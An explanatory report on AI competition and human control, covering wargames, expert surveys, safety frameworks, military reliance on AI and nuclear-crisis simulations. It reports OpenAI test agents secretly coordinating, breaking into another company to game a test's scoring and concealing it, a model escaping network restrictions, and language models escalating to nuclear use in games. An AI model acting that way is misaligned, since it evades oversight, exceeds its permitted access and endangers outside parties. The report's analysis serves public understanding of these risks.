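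These are facilitators' observations, not measurements from a controlled experiment. An exercise's designers also decide how much a lead is worth and how likely a careless developer is to cause a disaster, so a bad ending may partly reflect what they already believed. Exercises are more useful for finding moves that a formal model leaves out. In the models from 2013 onwards, a competitor mostly chooses how fast or how safely to develop its own AI. In an exercise, it can also negotiate, form an alliance or steal a rival's model.

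The results of an exercise also depend on who takes part. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page invites interested groups to run the organisation's tabletop exercise themselves or have its staff run it for them. People who ask to take part in an exercise about an AI crisis probably take the danger more seriously than the average minister does.

Other organisers have adapted that exercise. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour, four-round version played in Warsaw in September 2025 by 19 leaders of the animal movement. The organisers chose players for their potential influence on the movement and gave them roles that suited their expertise, in governments, AI developers, farming companies and campaign groups. It reports that moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode the players' efforts on animal welfare. This fits the worry that rivalry between states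 crowds out other aims, but it is weak evidence because the organisers wrote the starting scenario themselves and describe their forecasting as amateur.

A few dozen games are too few for firm statistics. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, points out that AI models can play thousands. However, the models' moves are not evidence of how ministers would act.

### What experts expect

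*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

The experts assessed how much harm each of 24 risks might cause over the following five years. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

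Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), or about 7% if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions.

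The fall is proportionally larger than for dangerous capabilities, which went from 21.5% to 12%. The panel may therefore see racing as easier to remedy than some other risks. One expert wrote that a little coordination would help a lot, and suggested that AI developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum safety standards. The expert was less confident about rivalry between states. However, Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

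The percentages are also easy to misread, because this study defines catastrophic harm much more broadly than human extinction or a permanent loss of control. One expert, commenting on a different risk, noted that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would meet the financial threshold. Another compared AI developers to car and chemical manufacturers that sold products despite knowing internally that they were likely to do great harm. Selling AI in this way could pass the threshold without any AI escaping human control.

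Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. People who study a danger may worry about it more than others do. When the whole panel chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. Saeri and colleagues add that subject experts often rate extreme outcomes as much more likely than forecasters with good track records do.

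The survey and the experiment are not completely separate sources of opinion either. The Anh Han co-wrote both the experiment and the Delphi study, and many of the Delphi study's authors served on the expert panel.

### From players to boards and cabinets

A player on Prolific decided alone, had two minutes for each move and could earn a bonus of up to £5. A company's board has far more at stake, more time and professional advice, and its directors can object to one another's plans, all of which may make it more careful. However, a player who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race, whereas directors seldom lose their own fortunes when their company causes an accident.

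A tabletop exercise is closer to the work of a cabinet than an experiment is, because players have to bargain with people who want different things. But players don't face the consequences that a minister who starts a dangerous race might, such as losing an election or fighting a war, so some may try a reckless move just to see what happens.

Experts can describe pressures that a game leaves out, such as lobbying by AI companies against regulation. But few of the experts in the Delphi study could make the decisions themselves. Nine worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments, while most of the others came from universities and other research organisations. Their answers are therefore largely forecasts of how other people will behave.

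The most useful finding for a real board is probably that players matched what their rivals did, but matching depends on what competitors can see of each other. In the experiment, each player saw the rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk. A board can see when a competitor launches a model, but it may never find out that the competitor spent two extra months testing it. If boards respond to rivals as the players did, they may copy a competitor's haste without noticing when it has been careful.

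## Have AI companies and governments put speed ahead of safety so far?

AI companies and governments have weakened safety commitments or refused restrictions several times, often citing a rival. But since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed some of their own work without waiting for anyone else. The companies' motives are easiest to examine in the safety rules they publish for themselves, because some of these rules now depend on what competitors do.

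### Safety frameworks and their clauses on rivals

A developer's safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability to speed up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", meaning it could create a new kind of severe danger, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

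OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it.

Another passage lets the risk that other companies' models already pose affect ordinary release decisions. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers that risk when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The conditions on lowering requirements do not apply to that judgement.

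There is a reasonable case for both provisions. Safeguards against misuse also block some legitimate requests, and they prevent little harm if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. But every company can use the same argument. Suppose the first unguarded model creates a 4% chance of a severe attack, and each further one adds half a percentage point. Ten more developers could each call their own contribution small, but together they would add 5 points, more than the first model did. The argument is also weaker for misaligned AI, because a second AI that escapes control is a separate danger whatever the first one does.

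Anthropic has changed its rules more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But in these versions Anthropic also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones.

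Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it promises to follow only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported in February that the promise to pause no longer applies if Anthropic believes it isn't ahead of its competitors.

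Anthropic recommends that developers protect models with the highest levels of ability against theft by the strongest plausible attackers. As an exception, rival companies and states that have joined a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as such attackers.

The evidence of competitive pressure is unusually direct in this case. An Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. However, Anthropic gave up the commitment in anticipation of a situation it fears but acknowledges had not yet arisen, in which one developer pauses and the others don't.

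Another possible explanation is that the old rules had become hard to apply. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a danger threshold, and without knowing that, a company would struggle to keep a promise to stop there. The new policy also adds duties, including published risk reports and some outside review. But these don't replace a promise to stop, because a company can report a high risk honestly and still go ahead.

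Giving up that promise may also have affected competitors. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to slowing down gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. A commitment that takes effect only after rivals have acted gives them no such reason, and if every developer makes one, they may all wait for each other.

Google DeepMind set a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It presented its protective measures as recommendations for the industry and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

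### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. Its agents had broken into a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a test of hacking ability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* notes that they also concealed what they were doing.

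*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company immediately paused runs of its frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. The company says the new security requirements have caused great cost and delay.

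OpenAI also admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It has since introduced wider monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

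Some evidence suggests haste played a part. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had told employees who warned of weak security that testing had to move as fast as possible. A year earlier, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. A developer in a hurry would also have had a reason to avoid monitoring that uses so much computing power.

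A Financial Times report, cited in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), is weaker evidence. According to the report, OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, a reorganisation that month may have had nothing to do with the break-in.

OpenAI may instead have misjudged which runs were dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. This suggests that both companies underestimated what their models could do, although both were also under pressure from the same race.

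A second incident at OpenAI points to technical difficulty as well. On September 20, a research model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Before the incident, OpenAI had spent two months rebuilding its defences and had accepted long delays, so haste is a less obvious explanation for this failure than for the first.

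Haste therefore probably made the July break-in more likely, but nobody has published evidence that OpenAI skipped a particular safeguard in that test to save time. OpenAI does not discuss the question in its August account of the changes.

### Warnings from employees

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

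thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early count found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though these percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The letter's wording made it easy to sign, since someone could support preparing for a slowdown without believing that one was necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised it for playing down the danger.

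These employees see the pressure from inside, so their agreement is better evidence than an outsider's guess. But the letter also suited their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording. A company that attributes its speed to competition has less need to justify its own choices, and a rule that slows everyone could help the companies already ahead.

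Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was harder to suspect of serving an employer because he had left Anthropic before his stock options vested. On September 8, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). He also warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, a warning echoed by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

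Coxon gave up the options, which suggests that he believed what he wrote but doesn't show that he was right about the risk. His charge is also hard to check against any single decision because it concerns the companies' overall direction.

The following weekend, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI all called for a slowdown. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the position of Anthropic and OpenAI to a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison fits what the companies say, but both have since delayed models without a binding agreement, so competition has not prevented every unilateral delay.

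### What OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed

OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update its rules before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical hacking ability, and it had to decide how to apply its rule on Critical models. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework. It allowed some training and testing of Astra under new security requirements, but a significant amount of other work on the model stayed on hold. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

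OpenAI accepted real delays, and when it explained the August changes, it did not cite rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own. But its framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the company decides what is adequate. An outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI resumed work because it met a demanding standard or because it wrote one it could meet quickly.

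On September 28, OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. Altman said the next day that pacing progress sometimes means not training a model at all, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the new safety requirements slow its releases.

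OpenAI's delay of the model is strong evidence against the idea that competition forces developers to release everything they build. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety ahead of profit, because the company may have had other reasons to wait. The model had trouble staying within its instructions, which customers would have noticed. Another accident, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, could also have hurt OpenAI far more than a late launch. And the company announced the delay the day before President Trump met AI executives, while lawmakers were under pressure to curb the technology.

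Anthropic's clearest delay came in November, when it postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved dozens of employees from building new models to work on security, monitoring and safeguards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Amodei called the decision precautionary and said no safety incident had prompted it. That makes the delay a better test than OpenAI's pauses, which came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic had also just become a public company, so it had new shareholders to satisfy.

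Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. His examples include delaying a model called Mythos, aggressively filtering out dangerous biology requests, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, points instead to its $500 billion in deals for computing power, its heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and its decision to drop its commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the choices Amodei lists were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

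The two lists are compatible, because a company can give up sales to reduce a particular danger while spending heavily to stay in front. This is especially likely if its leader believes, as Amodei does, that a company at the front has more influence on how others behave. None of the examples includes a decision to let a rival take the lead for good.

### The American case for speed

President Trump argued for speed in September 2026, when he wrote on his social network, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow AI down, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). On September 29, he described AI as a race between the United States and China with no second place, and promised never to stifle a technology that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

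Only part of that case depends on China. A president who expected AI to transform the economy might resist limits on it even if no other country could build it. Trump has said both that the US must outpace China in AI and that AI supports economic growth, so we can't tell from his statements which reason matters more to him.

Trump also said that he hadn't wanted to do much with China on AI because the United States was ahead, and asked why he would want to do anything. He treats the lead as a reason to keep going at full speed, whereas in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a larger lead makes the leader more careful. If a government that is ahead sees no need for restraint, and one that is behind thinks restraint is too risky, neither will slow down, whatever the size of the gap.

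The administration has done more about safety than this language suggests. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for years. Axios reports that this prompted the administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Trump also obtained a voluntary accord from AI executives, which is not legally enforceable.

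After that meeting, Amodei repeated the president's phrase that whoever wins AI wins, and added that the technology has very real risks. He had called for a slowdown earlier the same month. The two positions are consistent if he wants everyone to slow down while the United States stays ahead, but a Chinese official who heard both might well doubt that he meant the slowdown to be mutual.

### The Chinese case for speed

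China's government has given similar reasons. In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, the State Council, China's cabinet, described AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic development. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 also called for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

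The 2017 plan also called for AI to remain safe and controllable, but for years most companies published little about how they ensured this. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. Some companies may have run tests that they didn't publish.

Thorbecke finds that Chinese companies have recently become more careful. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests of severe risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model. In September, the government added loss of control to the list of risks in a policy document on AI safety, and officials have since announced plans for legislation that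 would cover AI from development to use.

The Chinese government has a reason for caution regardless of what the United States does, because the Communist Party wants to keep control of the country and an AI that nobody can control could threaten that. This motive may make Chinese restraint more dependable than a promise to a foreign rival would. But it might do less to limit AI systems that strengthen the party's control while creating risks for people elsewhere.

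China's recent steps also weaken the common American argument that safety measures would only give the lead to a rival that takes none. They don't refute it, because a country can publish safety reports and test models while still building them as fast as possible. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in November, they agreed in general terms that AI needs guardrails, but neither government announced a limit on the speed of development.

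### How much money depends on AI

A slowdown would now affect far more than AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations cites forecasts that AI investment will reach up to 2.5% of US GDP in 2027. Cutting that investment by a fifth would remove spending equal to up to 0.5% of GDP, though part of the loss would fall on foreign suppliers of chips and other equipment. Mills reports that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, an average of more than $1.4 trillion a year.

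Households also depend on AI through share prices. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. "Tied to" is loose, since many of these companies also have large businesses that would survive an AI slowdown. Even so, a government that restricted AI would risk lowering the value of many voters' savings before an election, and voters would not see any accident it prevented.

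However, investors don't always punish caution. AI shares fell in September after the leading companies called for a slowdown, but Anthropic's rose 8% when it announced its six-week delay. The calls threatened to slow the whole industry, whereas a short delay at one company may have reassured investors that it was avoiding an expensive accident. A single day's price movement can have many causes, so this comparison is only suggestive. Altman also said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing.

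An agreement between the US and China could remove the fear of falling behind, but the financial pressure not to slow down would remain. The companies would still have to earn back what they had spent, and the US government would still want to avoid a fall in investment.

### What nobody can observe

Companies and governments made all of these decisions while competing with rivals, so nobody can know what OpenAI would have monitored in July 2026 without Anthropic and Google as competitors, or what Trump would say about AI if China had no AI industry. A company without competitors might have tested its agents more carefully, or it might have been just as careless because fewer customers could leave and nobody could compare its safety work with a rival's.

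People's stated motives can't fill this gap. A developer may cite a rival because competition leaves it little choice, or because competition is a more acceptable reason than profit. The public record is also uneven. Companies announce when they hold back a model but rarely when they shorten testing, which the public learns about mostly from employees and journalists.

The closest available comparison is OpenAI's own behaviour before and after the break-in. Its main rivals were the same in August as in June, yet it added monitoring that it had previously left out. Competition therefore did not rule out the extra monitoring, at least by August. But the break-in had also made the consequences of another accident worse and put the whole industry under scrutiny, so the change can't show how careful OpenAI would have been without rivals.

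## How does reliance on AI in war and government weaken human control?

Deference to AI is harder to notice and criticise than a developer's decision to release a model too soon, because it can build up through many small choices that each seem reasonable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have made some kind of promise that a person will always decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. A government could technically keep that promise while its leaders approve whatever an AI recommends.

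### How deference builds up

Suppose a general staff spends three hours checking each operation its AI adviser proposes. A rival then adopts a similar system and can move its forces within an hour. If the staff kept to three hours, it would be reacting to events already over, so it cuts the check to 20 minutes. The officers know they will miss more mistakes, but they expect to lose more by being slow.

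AI has already shortened some military decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven system, which helps identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly cut the time it took for information to reach senior commanders from hours or days to minutes. This doesn't show that anyone cut the time for review, since commanders could have used the saved time for checking.

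Overruling the AI also becomes harder to justify as its advice improves. Suppose 5 out of every 100 recommendations are wrong, and an officer objects to 80% of the wrong ones but also to 10% of the good ones. On average, the officer will object 13.5 times and be right 4 times, or in about 30% of objections. If a better model gets only 1 in 100 wrong, the same officer will be right in about 7% of objections. The officer's judgement is as good as before, but a superior who looks at the record will see that the officer's objections are nearly always wrong.

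That record is misleading if some mistakes are far more harmful than others. Even with the better model, the officer's objections do more good than harm if acting on bad advice is over 12 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. This could easily be true of advice to attack another country. But nobody sees a disaster that an objection prevented, whereas a missed opportunity may be obvious.

As governments and militaries rely more on AI, the people who could check it may lose their skills or leave. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. This saves a lot of labor, but it also leaves far fewer people who could take over if the system failed.

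Skills may start to decline before an AI is good enough to replace anyone. When people expect AI to take over a task, employers have less reason to teach it and workers have less reason to learn it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". The paper makes this argument about the economy and offers no measurements. An army that saw the danger could keep training its officers to plan without AI, although it would have to pay for skills it rarely used.

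By this stage, giving up the AI would put the government at a disadvantage. Suppose the staff's planning rated 60 out of 100 before it had the AI and 90 with it. If its officers are now so out of practice that they would manage only 40 alone, switching off the AI would lower the rating by 50 points instead of 30, even though the AI is no better than before. A government that discovered a serious fault in the system might therefore keep using it, especially during a crisis.

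### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to a machine in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

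People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to defer to it than none at all. However, these figures do not measure automation bias directly, because they count changes made after good advice as well as bad, and someone who corrects a mistake because of good advice is using the AI as intended.

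Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which fits the idea that pressure encourages deference. But participants could see less of the aircraft in these rounds, which is a sensible reason to rely more on advice.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those where the AI was right. For the trials where it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the cadets' answers and 18% of the comparison group's showed automation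 bias, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that their adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told that testing was still going on (4.6%). This made little difference to the public. Military training may explain the cadets' response, but the experiment can't prove it because the cadets differed from the public in other ways too.

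Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust was a more common mistake than excessive trust. The 45% figure is probably too high, because they count people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The number of trials suggests that many of those who "rejected" correct advice had been right from the start.

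Armed forces can't avoid mistakes simply by telling officers to be sceptical of automated systems, because distrust can also be deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting a computer system's correct identification of it as civilian. In 2003, too much trust contributed to two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people. The missiles' automated systems failed, and the operators usually relied on the automated settings.

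These experiments may underestimate the deference that would develop over years of use. The AI was wrong about half the time, whereas a military would choose a system that was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate. Participants also had no superior who might blame them for overruling the AI.

### AI models in simulated crises

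Deference is more dangerous if an AI gives bad advice in situations where its users expect good advice. To see how language models handle a crisis, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran games in which one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. The model could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in some way, and most did so even in games that began without a conflict. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons.

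Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for the battlefield. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

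GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Governments would probably rely on AI most when time was short, so a model that seemed restrained in tests without deadlines could be more aggressive in actual use. But only some of Payne's scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that made a concession would usually have lost territory. Real leaders can gain from a concession, for instance by ending a crisis that neither side wants.

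Jensen and colleagues instead tested eight models with single multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios. They asked each version of a question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap between under 2% and 95% arises because the studies count different things. Jensen and colleagues count individual answers, while Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of 31-decision games would include it. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's rules or from one side's escalation provoking the other.

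The models' inconsistency may matter more to a commander than their average aggressiveness. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and something milder in others. If a commander's staff asked once and followed the AI's recommendation, chance could decide whether the country made a nuclear threat. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

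None of this shows that AI would lead a real government into a war. The models played alone or answered a single question, with no officers to challenge them and no lives at stake. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', but they mention a non-nuclear wargame between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

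A game may also bring out behaviour that a model would not show as an adviser. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which reports the experiment with Japanese, notes that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the same choice was a move in an academic game. A better test of deference would give an AI adviser to only some groups of officers in a simulated crisis, then compare the groups' decisions.

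### Riskier access in wartime

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers don't fight each other directly could make loss of control over AI more likely and more harmful. A state that is losing ground may deploy an AI before it knows the system is safe. If the war has killed its officials or driven them abroad, the state may also let AI take over some of their work in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned AI would then have more information and power to pursue its own goals.

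War also makes a failure harder to notice and stop. If an AI sends troops to the wrong place, its users may be unable to tell whether it malfunctioned, received false information from the enemy or sent them there deliberately. Even if they suspect the AI, they may not dare to switch it off during an attack.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses about such wars. They don't estimate the size of the risk, and they note that it depends on smaller states and armed groups getting highly capable AI. Kahn and colleagues describe how Ukraine and Israel have both used AI systems to support military decisions in wartime, but this does not show that either gave a misaligned AI dangerous access. Soldiers whose lives depend on a system also want it to be predictable, which is a reason to expect more caution in war.

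Even a small effect could matter because wars are common. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies AI to an army can limit the army's deference to AI by refusing to allow certain uses. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which already used its Claude models in classified systems. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The talks collapsed in early 2026.

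In March, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the decision cancelled Anthropic's military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business.

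The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

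Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The appeals court majority still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited cases in which the model had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

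Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. On November 18, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These limits are much broader than the two that had caused the talks to fail.

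Both sides can reasonably claim to be protecting human control. A ban on fully autonomous weapons keeps a person involved in decisions to kill. But an elected government has good reason not to let a private company decide what its armed forces may do, and not to depend on software that the company could change. US policy already requires human oversight of the use of force, so the department could object to Anthropic's terms without wanting to remove people from those decisions.

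The dispute could make other developers less willing to set limits. A company that sees a competitor lose billions over two restrictions might decide not to ask for any. The appeals court added to that pressure by treating restrictions built into a model as a possible threat to national security. However, the California ruling gives companies some protection against punishment for what they say in public.

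The dispute also shows how hard it can be for the military to stop using an AI. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. By November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities. The department could therefore drop one supplier's model, but that is much easier than giving up AI altogether if a rival can supply a replacement.

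### Whether states would still need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues apply the worry about deference in armies to whole societies. They argue that governments listen to their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the armed forces. This need has influenced even governments that don't hold fair elections. States had a reason to build schools when they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they wanted motivated soldiers.

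If AI did most of the work and its profits provided most of the tax revenue, a government would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens. It would still depend on whoever ran the AI systems. People might keep the right to vote, but they would lose much of the bargaining power they get from being able to strike, withhold taxes or refuse to serve.

An automated army or police force would remove another check on the government. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officers can overthrow a ruler who goes too far. An AI that did exactly what the government wanted would not refuse, and it could help the government find and stop protesters before they gathered. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI follow its developers' intentions would not be enough to keep people in control of the state.

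Competition makes it hard to resist replacing people with AI. A country that kept human officials and soldiers to protect its democracy might fall behind one that replaced them. As in the general staff, each step could bring a real benefit, such as less crime, less corruption or better public services, and people might not notice how little influence they had left.

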